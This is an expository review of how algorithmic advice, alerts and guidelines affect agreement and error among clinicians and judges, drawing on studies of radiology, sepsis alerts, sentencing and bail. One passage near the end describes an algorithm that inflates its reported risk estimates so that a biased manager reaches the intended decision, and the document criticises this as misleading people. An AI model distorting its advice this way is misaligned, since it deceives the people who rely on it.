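### Shared error

Agreement is valuable in medicine partly because it is a sign of accuracy. If two doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, it is more likely to be right, provided they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is weaker evidence once both rely on the same AI, because they may both repeat its errors.

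Some screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, so that one can catch what the other misses. If each radiologist misses 10 percent of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 1 percent (0.10 × 0.10).

Now suppose an AI cuts each radiologist's miss rate to 8 percent, but the two tend to miss the same cancers because the AI gives them both the same false reassurance. If *m* is the miss rate and *c* is the correlation between their misses, the share of cancers that both miss is:

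*m*² + *c* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both radiologists miss a cancer is 0.0064 + 0.0368, or about 4.3 percent. Each radiologist has improved, and they now agree on about 93 percent of cancers instead of 82 percent, but as a pair they miss more than four times as many cancers as before. A study that measured only individual accuracy and kappa would show improvement in both.

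The example probably exaggerates the harm, because some tumors are hard for anyone to see and the radiologists would have tended to miss the same ones without AI. If their misses already had a correlation of 0.3, both would have missed the same 3.7 percent of cancers, and the increase to 4.3 percent with AI would be small. Whether AI makes things worse depends on how much it adds to the errors that people already share.

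He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Tool and Trainer?* that AI can make trainees less likely to make the same errors as each other. At a large teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees who were new to reading scans classified 30 lung nodules on CT as benign or malignant. Some had help from an AI while learning, some while reading the 30 scans, some at both stages and some at neither. The researchers then formed imaginary committees of three trainees from the same group and took the majority's diagnosis. They compared the accuracy of each group's committees with what it would have been if the members' errors had been unrelated.

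| When trainees had AI | One trainee's accuracy | Committee's accuracy | Committee's accuracy if errors were unrelated | Cost of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| While learning | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| While reading | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Trainees who had AI while reading scans made fewer errors and shared fewer of them, so a committee gained more from having three members. The results were mixed for trainees who had AI only during training. When one of them got a scan wrong, on average about 41 of the other 83 in the group did too, compared with 47 in the group that never had AI and 26 in the group that had it only while reading. But shared errors reduced the accuracy of the training-only group's committees slightly more than that of committees that never had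 AI. The training-only group had all learned from the same ten cases with the same AI markings, so they may have picked up some of the same misconceptions.

The AI was wrong about 5 of the 30 scans, but the trainees who had it only while reading still gave the right answer on these two-thirds of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would all have been wrong about the same five scans, and a committee would have been no better than one person. Without AI, many trainees misjudged the same difficult scans, and the AI presumably corrected some of these shared errors.

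Beginners who have just attended the same one-hour lecture may share more errors than radiologists who trained in different hospitals. A shared AI could therefore reduce independence more among experienced readers. The result is still strong evidence that using the same AI does not always lead readers to make the same errors. Shared errors are most likely when readers follow the AI closely and it fails on cases they would have judged correctly, or at least differently, on their own.

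A hospital can check for shared errors only if it knows what its clinicians would have decided without the AI. Amoei and colleagues propose recording each clinician's diagnosis before revealing the model's, then counting the cases that both get wrong. In their invented example, clinicians err in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent, so both should be wrong in about 0.7 percent if their errors are independent. If both are wrong in 1.5 percent, the model catches fewer of the clinicians' errors than one would expect from its accuracy. But the audit would have to be very large. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass the proposed test in only 3 percent of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits of 20,000.

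### Following wrong advice

Clinicians follow wrong advice, though not always. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience gave far fewer correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which incorrect recommendations from language models lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

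An experiment that deliberately gives clinicians wrong advice can show that they are susceptible to it, but not how often it will mislead them at work. That depends on how often the AI is wrong in cases the clinician would have judged correctly. The Singapore study gives some idea of this. The AI was right in 67 percent of its disagreements with junior residents about mammograms and 55 percent of its disagreements with consultants. A junior resident who always deferred to the AI would have corrected about two errors for each one introduced. A consultant who did so would have corrected 174 errors and introduced 145, which would have slightly improved accuracy but removed nearly all independent judgment.

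Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer protects their independent judgment, but it may also prevent the AI from making them more consistent. The prostate radiologists worked in this order and hardly changed their scores, so they remained independent and disagreed as much as before. The sleep scorers also decided first but changed many more of their marks, so deciding first does not always stop people from moving toward the AI.

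When the AI's suggestions come first, some readers may stop looking for anything else. In one session of the sleep study, the scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start, without explanations. The scorer who marked the most arousals checked only the stretches the AI had highlighted. A second scorer who did the same would agree with the first about every stretch the AI hadn't highlighted, and both would miss any arousal the AI had missed.

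## Do clinicians differ in which alerts and guidelines they ignore?

Clinicians override much of the computerized advice they receive in daily practice, and some override far more than others. Doctors on a ward get this advice in the middle of other work, whereas radiologists in reader studies set time aside to look at an AI's suggestions. The advice comes as a drug alert, a prompt on an order form or a score from a published guideline, and doctors can often dismiss it with one click.

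### From warning to override

Some alerts follow a simple rule. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where a pop-up message warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Newer systems use machine learning to estimate the risk instead. Clinicians who override an alert sometimes have to choose a reason from a list.

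Clinicians who override an alert have not always ignored its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. In 60 percent of these overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Those doctors may have heeded the warning while keeping the prescription, or they may have chosen the reason that was quickest to select.

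Many alerts are false alarms, partly because designers would rather send an unnecessary warning than miss a sick patient. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on the records of 17,441 hospital stays. The model flagged 3,532, of which only 388 involved sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 89 percent of the time but would have ignored warnings about 388 of the 557 patients with sepsis.

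Clinicians who see many useless alerts may stop paying attention to the useful ones, which is called alert fatigue. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership cites a study in which clinicians' chance of accepting an alert fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder about the same visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepts half of all single reminders would accept about 17 percent when a visit has four. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode more alerts over 18 months, with a larger increase among those who received more alerts. Both results fit alert fatigue, though doctors who receive many alerts may also receive less useful ones.

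### Clinician by clinician

*Provider variation in responses to warnings* (2016) measured how much clinicians differ, using 157,482 responses by 1,717 clinicians to six kinds of prescribing warning. Clinicians overrode 45 percent of warnings on average. Differences between clinicians accounted for 11 percent of the variability in responses, and the rest came from the patients, the warnings and chance.

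Eleven percent would correspond to a standard deviation of about 16.5 percentage points in clinicians' override rates. A clinician one standard deviation below the average would override about 29 percent of warnings, and one a standard deviation above it would override about 62 percent.

Some of these differences may come from the patients each clinician sees. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4 percent of these alerts, while family and internal medicine clinicians overrode 52 percent. But clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by the study's counts, only about 4 percent for patients who had not. Family doctors probably see many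 patients who want to renew a painkiller prescription that has caused no trouble.

Clinicians in that study were also less likely to override an alert when the genetic result was more serious (30 percent, against 39 percent for milder results). *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* examined an emergency department where doctors overrode 57 percent of drug alerts for the sickest patients and 69 percent for the least sick. In both places, clinicians seem to have considered the patient at least some of the time.

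When reviewers check overrides against patients' records, the share they judge appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. Across the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, that share ranged from 29 to 100 percent. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68 percent appropriate, but many of the rest put patients at risk of harm to the heart or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

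Overrides of alerts about drugs and kidney function were much harder to defend. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged only 29 percent of 289 overrides appropriate. Most of those were appropriate because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily. The 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95 percent of their alerts, compared with 79 percent for the other prescribers. Reviewers approved a slightly smaller share of the heaviest overriders' dismissals, which suggests that these clinicians were hardly distinguishing between alerts rather than making more well-founded exceptions.

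These reviews share the weakness of examining only the alerts that clinicians overrode, not the ones they accepted. If 68 percent of all drug-interaction alerts were safe to override, clinicians who picked alerts to override at random would also be right in 68 percent of their overrides. As with bail judges, an override rate doesn't show whether someone is overriding the right recommendations.

### Three seconds per alert

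Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, examined whether 1,152 doctors at a hospital campus in Singapore responded to an alert out of habit. The alert appeared when a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time, which raises the risk of infection, and prompted the doctor to remove the catheter or give a reason for keeping it. Doctors could also dismiss the alert, and did so 91 percent of the 66,049 times it appeared. They dismissed 73 percent of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13 percent in under one second. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds for a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds for the sixtieth.

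Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score that started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new score = old score + *α* × (response − old score)

The response is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how quickly habits form. If *α* is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to about 0.65. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of that doctor dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 percent higher. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

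Differences between doctors accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in catheter alert dismissals that the model could not otherwise explain. The 11 percent for prescribing warnings comes from a different model, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But it would make sense for the doctor to matter more with the catheter alert, because it always repeated the same message, while the prescribing warnings covered six kinds of problem.

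The quick dismissals are good evidence that doctors were not reading the alert each time, but weaker evidence that patients were harmed. The alert returned whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone removed the catheter or explained why it should stay. A doctor who dismissed it seven times and then acted on it would count as dismissing seven alerts out of eight. Some doctors may also have known already that the patient needed the catheter, or have left the decision to the team in charge. Their habit scores would rise as fast as those of doctors who had never considered whether the patient needed the catheter.

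### Dismissing real cases of sepsis

Clinicians respond to some predictive alerts. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. The system flagged 82 percent of the patients who turned out to have sepsis. Over two years, 1,965 clinicians responded to 89 percent of the alerts by recording whether they thought the patient had sepsis, and they agreed with 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated.

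Other hospitals have had much less success. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic records. In interviews for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed Epic's alerts when they were already checking for sepsis or were not on the patient's main team. Both reasons are sensible, since the alert added nothing or reached the wrong person.

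Henry and colleagues compare groups of clinicians, not individuals. For patients with sepsis, a response to the alert within three hours depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Emergency staff were 22 percent more likely to respond in time than other clinicians, and so were clinicians who had recently responded to another alert. Being over 70 was the only patient characteristic that made a clear difference. Clinicians were less likely to respond in time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Repeated alerts may therefore build a habit of responding or of dismissing, depending on what the clinician did before.

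Patients' characteristics mattered more once a clinician had looked at the alert. Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 alerts that clinicians had responded to within three hours, all for patients who had sepsis and went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts (29 percent). They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked some of the usual symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. This looks like clinical reasoning, but it also means clinicians tended to dismiss alerts in the less obvious cases, where an alert could have helped most.

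Clinicians also dismissed more of these alerts in the evening and at night, even after Henry and colleagues accounted for the patients' condition. If the same people become more dismissive late in the day, this pattern is occasion noise. But night shifts may have different staff, in which case the pattern is partly a difference between clinicians.

### Do order prompts make doctors more alike?

*Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of 3,511 clinicians, some of whom saw an alert when they ordered an expensive scan that was probably inappropriate. The alerts reduced such orders on average. A trial of this size could also show whether clinicians who received alerts differed less from one another than those who did not.

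Before-and-after studies of the variation between clinicians seem to be rare, as they are for bail judges. *Can feedback approaches reduce unwarranted clinical variation?* describes two projects to reduce unnecessary scans for back pain. In one, doctors had to consult a colleague if a scan's value was uncertain, and they received quarterly reports comparing their ordering with others'. MRI use fell by about a third. In the other, 43 emergency doctors had to complete a checklist before ordering, and their median number of orders fell by 13 percent.

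Neither result shows whether the doctors became more alike. Two doctors who scan 30 and 15 percent of their patients could both cut back by a third, to 20 and 10 percent. The gap would narrow from 15 percentage points to 10, but the first doctor would still scan twice the share of patients. If only the second doctor cut back, the gap would widen to 20 points.

Doctors can also differ in whether they use a tool at all. In *Implementation science-guided rollout of a standalone radiology clinical decision support system*, only 11 of 23 emergency doctors in Singapore used a new tool for choosing scans, and the share of appropriate orders did not change significantly. When ordering does change, the tool may not be the reason. In *Implementation of Electronic Clinical Decision Support for Radiology Referrals*, an Australian emergency service reduced its CT scans from 44 to 40 per 100 visits during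 a staff education campaign, before its tool went live, and the rate then stayed about the same.

The closest test of variation compared Dutch general practitioners who used an advice system with those who did not, rather than the same doctors before and after they adopted it. *Do decision support systems influence variation in prescription?* found that 89 percent of prescriptions by daily users matched the system's recommendations, compared with 75 percent among non-users. Yet prescribing varied about as much in both groups.

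One reason may be that the system often suggested several drugs for the same diagnosis, so two doctors could both follow its advice and still give the same patient different drugs. Prescribing varied more when the list of suggestions was longer. The study also measures variation indirectly, by how concentrated prescribing is on a few drugs. Two doctors who each always prescribed a single drug would look perfectly consistent on such a measure, even if they never chose the same one.

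### Knowing a guideline and following it

Doctors might depart from a guideline because they don't know it, know something it leaves out, or prefer their own way of working. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate these explanations by studying atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Blood thinners, mainly warfarin at the time, prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding.

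The CHADS2 score estimates a patient's risk of stroke. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. Guidelines from 2006 and 2008 recommended blood thinners for patients with two points or more. Abaluck and colleagues followed about 5,800 doctors who treated 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system between 2002 and 2013.

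They counted a doctor as aware of the guideline from the first time the doctor mentioned CHADS2 in a patient's notes. A doctor could know about the score without writing it down, so this date marks when a doctor began to use it. After that date, doctors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to treat patients with scores of 0 or 1, and perhaps 1.7 points more likely to treat those with higher scores. But they still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases. Adherence varied considerably among doctors, and few followed the guideline 80 percent of the time.

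To find out whether the departures were justified, Abaluck and colleagues used machine learning on data from eight randomized trials to estimate how much each patient would benefit from treatment. Treatment reduced the yearly risk of stroke by about 6 percentage points for patients with a lot to gain and about 3 points for those with less. Doctors treated 49.8 percent of patients and prevented 49.4 percent of preventable strokes, about the same as if they had chosen patients at random. Making every doctor aware of the CHADS2 score would have achieved very little, but treating the same number of patients in order of their scores would have prevented 14 percent more strokes, and using the full estimates of benefit would have prevented 22 percent more.

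Doctors often withhold blood thinners from frail patients because they fear bleeding. Abaluck and colleagues found that frailty, the risk of falls and similar factors explained little of doctors' choices. But their calculation of the benefits of strict adherence assumed that treatment adds the same risk of bleeding for every patient, because the trials could not show who would be harmed most.

The same researchers dropped that assumption in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) and reached a different conclusion. Patients who gain the most protection from stroke also tend to have the highest risk of bleeding even without treatment. The veterans' risk of bleeding was also higher, at 5.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent among the trial patients.

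In an invented example, treatment lowers the risk of stroke by 6 percentage points in one group of patients and by 3 in another. Without treatment, the first group has an 8 percent risk of bleeding and the second has a 2 percent risk. If treatment adds 2 points of bleeding risk for everyone, it prevents 3 strokes per bleed in the first group and 1.5 in the second. If it instead raises each patient's existing bleeding risk by 40 percent, it adds 3.2 points in the first group and 0.8 in the second. It then prevents about 1.9 strokes per bleed in the first group and 3.75 in the second, so the second group should have priority, even though CHADS2 would probably favor the first.

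If the harm from treatment is unrelated to its benefit, none of the doctors did better than strict use of CHADS2. If the harm rises in proportion to the patient's existing risk, more than 90 percent of them did better, and following the score strictly could be worse than treating patients at random. The trials are too small to show which assumption is right, so the earlier finding that doctors should have followed the guideline more closely is much less secure.

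Doctors' departures from guidelines may still contain useful knowledge when pooled. Chan, one of the researchers, reports that ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them works better than strictly following the known guidelines. Pooling the decisions keeps what doctors have in common, such as caution about bleeding, and averages out their individual preferences. But each patient sees one doctor, and doctors varied widely in how likely they were to prescribe a blood thinner.

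Clinicians make many informed exceptions, but personal habit seems to better explain why some override so much more than others. Shared caution about bleeding could justify many departures from the guideline, but it cannot explain why doctors disagree about whether to treat the same patient. Doctors may have private information about some patients, but the extra medical details that Abaluck and colleagues examined explained little of their choices. Many overrides of drug alerts were also sound, but the prescribers who overrode alerts most did not make appropriate decisions more often than others.

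## What makes advice narrow differences instead of moving them?

Doctors and bail judges can easily override most advice. Advice that is harder to refuse might bring different people's decisions closer together. The longest test of this idea comes from the US federal courts, where sentencing guidelines were binding from 1987 and became advisory in 2005. Like a risk tool, the guidelines use fixed rules to turn facts about a case into a recommendation, although they are not software.

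### Binding guidelines, then advisory ones

Federal judges had wide freedom before the sentencing guidelines. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes an experiment in which 50 judges chose sentences after reading identical reports. For one offender, the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose 3 years.

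Under the guidelines, a judge used a table of 258 boxes, with rows for the seriousness of the offense and columns for the offender's record. Each box gave a range of sentences, with the maximum only about 25 percent above the minimum. A judge could go outside the range only for limited reasons, such as the defendant's help in prosecuting someone else.

Anderson and colleagues studied 77,201 cases from 26 court offices that assigned cases to judges at random, and they corrected for sampling error. The average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap also shrank among judges who served both before and after the change, so turnover does not explain the fall.

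Bail research lacks this kind of before-and-after comparison of individual judges. The sentencing guidelines, however, may not have caused all of the narrowing. Congress had passed mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not yet come under the guidelines.

The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*. In December 2007, it told appeal courts to defer more to judges who went outside the range, and it let judges reject guidelines they disagreed with. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer before *Booker* and 5.3 months longer after the 2007 decisions. Yang (2014), the published version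 of the paper, covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that the differences doubled.

If judges' averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.3 months, two judges picked at random differ by about 6 months on average. Anderson and colleagues found a difference of 5.7 months for convicted defendants in 1986–87. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different courts and use different methods, but judges seem to have ended up about as many months apart as they were before the guidelines.

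Neither change was an experiment. Rhodes, Kling and colleagues (2015) warn in *Federal Sentencing Disparity* that even data from before and after *Booker* would leave its effect uncertain. But differences shrank when the guidelines began to bind judges and grew when they stopped binding them, and coincidence is less likely to explain both shifts than either one alone.

How much advice constrains people may also depend less on its legal status than on whether anyone reviews departures from it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared 413 judges in 30 cities by how far their sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the recommended range. The standard deviation among judges in the same city averaged 5.8 percentage points between *Booker* and the 2007 decisions, 7.7 over the next four years and 8.3 from late 2011 to 2017.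 The guidelines were advisory throughout, but the larger increase came after the 2007 decisions, when appeal courts began to defer more to judges.

### Does the increase matter?

Judges used their new freedom unevenly. Yang describes a study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston. Some went below the recommended range in about 16 percent of cases both before and after *Booker*, while others increased their rate to as much as 53 percent. The guidelines still gave every judge the same recommendation, but a defendant's sentence now depended more on whether the judge chose to follow it.

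Pattern noise seems to have grown too. Cohen and Yang found that, compared with Democratic-appointed judges, Republican-appointed judges sentenced Black defendants to 3 more months relative to similar non-Black defendants. This difference was substantially larger when judges had more discretion.

Some people see part of the increase as progress. Law360 quotes a comment that the disparity "has generally been driven by judges aspiring to be more lenient" than overly severe guidelines. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 40 months but the guidelines recommend 60. If every judge follows the guidelines, the judges agree perfectly, but every sentence is 20 months too long. If half the judges then switch to 40 months, the two groups differ by 20 months, but the average error falls by half. Kate Stith, who co-wrote the 1999 study, later defended the advisory system as a success in an article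 with Amy Baron-Evans. In a 2010 survey of federal judges that Yang cites, 75 percent said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory system.

This is a good argument against making severe guidelines binding again, but it doesn't justify the gap between judges. A defendant whose judge still gives 60 months gains nothing from another judge's leniency. If the guidelines were too severe, lowering them to 40 months while keeping them binding would have corrected the error for everyone.

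A more general defense is that judges need discretion to respond to individual circumstances. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, a research center that collects court records, makes this point and adds that differences between judges are not necessarily unwarranted. But judges who are randomly assigned comparable cases should see about the same mix of circumstances, so their average sentences should be similar. TRAC compared judges within 159 federal courthouses and found that their median sentences were identical in seven courthouses and differed by more than 60 months in five.

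Binding rules can also shift discretion to people who act before the judge. When the sentence depends on the charge and the weight of the drugs, prosecutors and undercover agents have more influence over it. Anderson and colleagues note that a sentence reduction for helping the prosecution requires a prosecutor's consent. In 1994, defendants received it in 49 percent of cases in eastern Pennsylvania and 8.5 percent in Connecticut. Yang found that prosecutors seem to decide whether to use mandatory minimums partly based on which judge has the case. A binding risk score could give similar power to the court officers who enter the data.

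### Releasing people without asking a judge

For some defendants, Kentucky went further than binding advice and removed the judge from the decision. The state's 2011 law had only recommended release, and it had little lasting effect on how many people got out of jail. Between 2013 and 2017, the state phased in Administrative Release, which let eligible defendants go home on a promise to return, without bail or a judge's decision.

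Defendants were eligible if they had a risk score below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12 and faced only certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor charges, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. About 21 percent of all cases qualified. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties before and after the program began.

Judges had been releasing only about 20 percent of eligible defendants on a simple promise to return, although the state considered them low risk. The Kentucky program raised that rate by 50 percentage points, compared with 11 for an earlier reform, cited by Albright, that left the decision to officials' discretion. The program also cut the time eligible defendants spent in jail by 42 percent. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests did not clearly change.

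Albright doesn't report how much judges differed, but the program must have removed nearly all of their differences in eligible defendants' cases, because judges no longer decided those cases. It probably also made counties more alike. Before the program, some counties required money up front from most people arrested for minor offenses, while others mostly set bail that defendants owed only if they broke the conditions of release.

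Judges decided the other four-fifths of cases as before. In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 percent of eligible defendants and 60 percent of the rest, while a strict judge releases 50 and 40 percent. If 21 percent of defendants are eligible, the judges' overall release rates differ by about 24 percentage points. Automatically releasing eligible defendants reduces the gap to about 16 points, but an ineligible defendant's chance of release still differs by 20 points between the two judges.

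In Kentucky, bail amounts for ineligible defendants did not change after the program began. This suggests that judges did not become harsher in the cases they still decided, though it cannot show whether their decisions became more or less alike.

An automatic rule also makes small differences in the score matter more. A shoplifter who scores 7 goes home, while one who scores 8 has to wait for a judge. That gives police and pretrial officers a reason to adjust charges or scores, just as binding guidelines gave prosecutors more influence over sentences. Albright looked for signs that they did this when the program began and found none.

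Defaults are a weaker way to limit discretion. Allegheny County staff dismissed more than a third of the reports that the software had set to screen-in by default. Staff could use what they knew about a family to correct a bad score, but they could also continue to differ from one another in when they overrode the default.

### When a mistake costs more

People may follow advice because it tells them something or because they fear the consequences of ignoring it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess build a model that separates these reasons. Their judge can make two mistakes: detaining someone who would have behaved well, or releasing someone who goes on to misbehave. She releases a defendant if the estimated chance of misconduct is no higher than this limit:

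limit = cost of needless detention / (cost of needless detention + cost of mistaken release)

If she gives needless detention a cost of 1 and mistaken release a cost of 4, her limit is 1/5, or 20 percent.

A recommendation to detain gives the judge information, so it should raise her estimate of the risk. It may also make a mistaken release worse for her, because she could face criticism or an audit if she releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime. If this adds 5 to the weight she gives a mistaken release, the risk above which she detains someone falls to 10 percent.

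Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent after considering the recommendation. The two original costs alone would lead her to release him, but the added cost leads her to detain him. This is over-adherence, because she follows the recommendation even though everything she knows, including the recommendation itself, favors release. Her private information, such as his having missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, no longer affects the decision.

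The added penalty for a mistake has no effect when the judge is certain how a defendant will behave, because she then expects to make none. It can have a large effect when behavior is hard to predict. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. This cannot happen in their model if the judge interprets the advice correctly and treats it only as information.

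The model has one decision maker, but adding a second shows how advice can reduce differences or create them. Suppose a stricter colleague gives mistaken release a weight of 9, which sets her limit at 10 percent, compared with the first judge's 20 percent. If releasing someone against advice adds 5 to that weight for both judges, her limit falls to about 7 percent and the first judge's falls to 10 percent, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 3.

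But judges may not feel the same pressure. If two judges both start with a limit of 20 percent and only one fears losing an election, a recommendation to detain might lower her limit to 10 percent and leave her colleague's unchanged. The advice would then create a disagreement between them. This example is realistic, because judges facing competitive elections did become more likely to follow advice to detain as the vote approached.

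Putting equal pressure on two judges does not always narrow their differences either. As in Albright's earlier model of blame, advice to release can raise both judges' risk limits and widen the gap between them. The judges might still disagree less often if few defendants recommended for release have a risk between the two limits.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people follow one recommendation too readily, the algorithm should give it less often, and that it should give no recommendation when it is least certain. Withholding advice lets judges use their own knowledge in borderline cases. But people often disagree most about those cases, as the radiologists did about scans in the middle of the scale, so withholding advice may preserve much of the variation that a court wants to reduce.

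Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller*, consider the opposite approach, in which an algorithm learns how each person responds and adjusts its advice to get the decision it was designed to produce. In one of their examples, a loan manager is too pessimistic about good applicants. An applicant's true chance of repaying is 80 percent, but the algorithm reports 94 percent because the manager will reduce it to 80. If the algorithm adjusted its advice for each manager, they could all reach the same decision.

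This would reduce differences by misleading people, and it would work only under the strong assumptions that the algorithm can identify the right decision and that the manager has no information the algorithm lacks. Xu and Dean also show that once people realize what the algorithm is doing and adjust for it, its advice can convey only a rough range. A court that tried this might therefore give its judges less information than if it had shown them the true estimates.

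### What to show, and when

Showing people a score can reduce their differences over how risky someone is, but not over how much risk to accept. Two judges who both believe that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court will still disagree if one accepts a risk of up to 20 percent and the other up to 40. A recommended action can reduce both kinds of difference if people follow it. Kentucky's judges followed such recommendations very unevenly after 2011.

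Most of the sleep scorers still moved closer together when asked to decide before seeing advice, but the prostate radiologists did not. The task may partly explain the difference, since adding a missed mark is easier than admitting a wrong diagnosis.

People can also become more consistent by reviewing the judgments on which they differ from most others, as in the apartment experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. This feedback does not depend on an algorithm's accuracy, but it could still lead to shared error if someone who was right joins a mistaken majority in response.

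*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether advice from several AI systems helps people avoid relying on one system's mistakes. The 348 participants, recruited online, predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed daters would want to meet again. They made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was a simple model that was right in exactly 70 percent of the test cases, and a language model wrote its explanations.

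People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. If the advisers' errors had been unrelated, a majority of three would have been right about 78 percent of the time and a majority of five about 84 percent. But the advisers were all models trained on the same data, so they probably shared some errors, and people also had more advice to absorb. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

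Tsuchiya and Baba measured accuracy and reliance, not whether participants agreed with one another. Unanimous advisers would probably bring people's predictions closer together, even when the advisers were wrong. Divided advisers might not, because each person can side with whichever adviser supports their original prediction. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about judges, who have more experience and more at stake than the participants. Experiments that give sitting judges advice from a language model and measure the spread of their decisions seem to be rare.

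### How reliance changes over time

Advice may affect a decision maker very differently on the first day than a year later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* splits the long-run effect of a tool into an immediate effect, from seeing advice for the first time, and a habituation effect, from getting used to it. It also defines a skilling effect as the difference between someone who loses a familiar tool and someone who never had it.

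In a hypothetical example, doctors diagnose 70 percent of patients correctly without a tool, 76 percent when they first use it and 72 percent after a year. If they then lose the tool, they get 67 percent right. The immediate effect is 6 points, habituation reduces it by 4, and the long-run benefit is 2. The skilling effect is minus 3, because the doctors have become worse at working alone.

A one-day trial would show a benefit of 6 points. A yearlong trial that hid the advice in randomly chosen cases could also mislead. If the doctors came to depend on the tool just as much while seeing it only some of the time, the trial would compare 72 percent with 67 and show a benefit of 5 points. The Dane County researchers, who randomized by case, looked for signs that earlier advice had affected later decisions. They found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

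Over time, people may follow a tool more automatically, develop alert fatigue, or learn when to trust it. The paper shows that randomizing by case gives biased results in all three situations.

These changes could also make decision makers less alike without affecting the average. For example, 20 screeners might each follow 60 percent of recommendations in the first month, but a year later ten might follow 80 percent and the other ten 40 percent. The average would still be 60 percent, but a family's treatment would depend much more on who takes the call. The effects defined in the paper are averages across people, so researchers would also need to estimate habituation separately for each screener, which would take many decisions per person.

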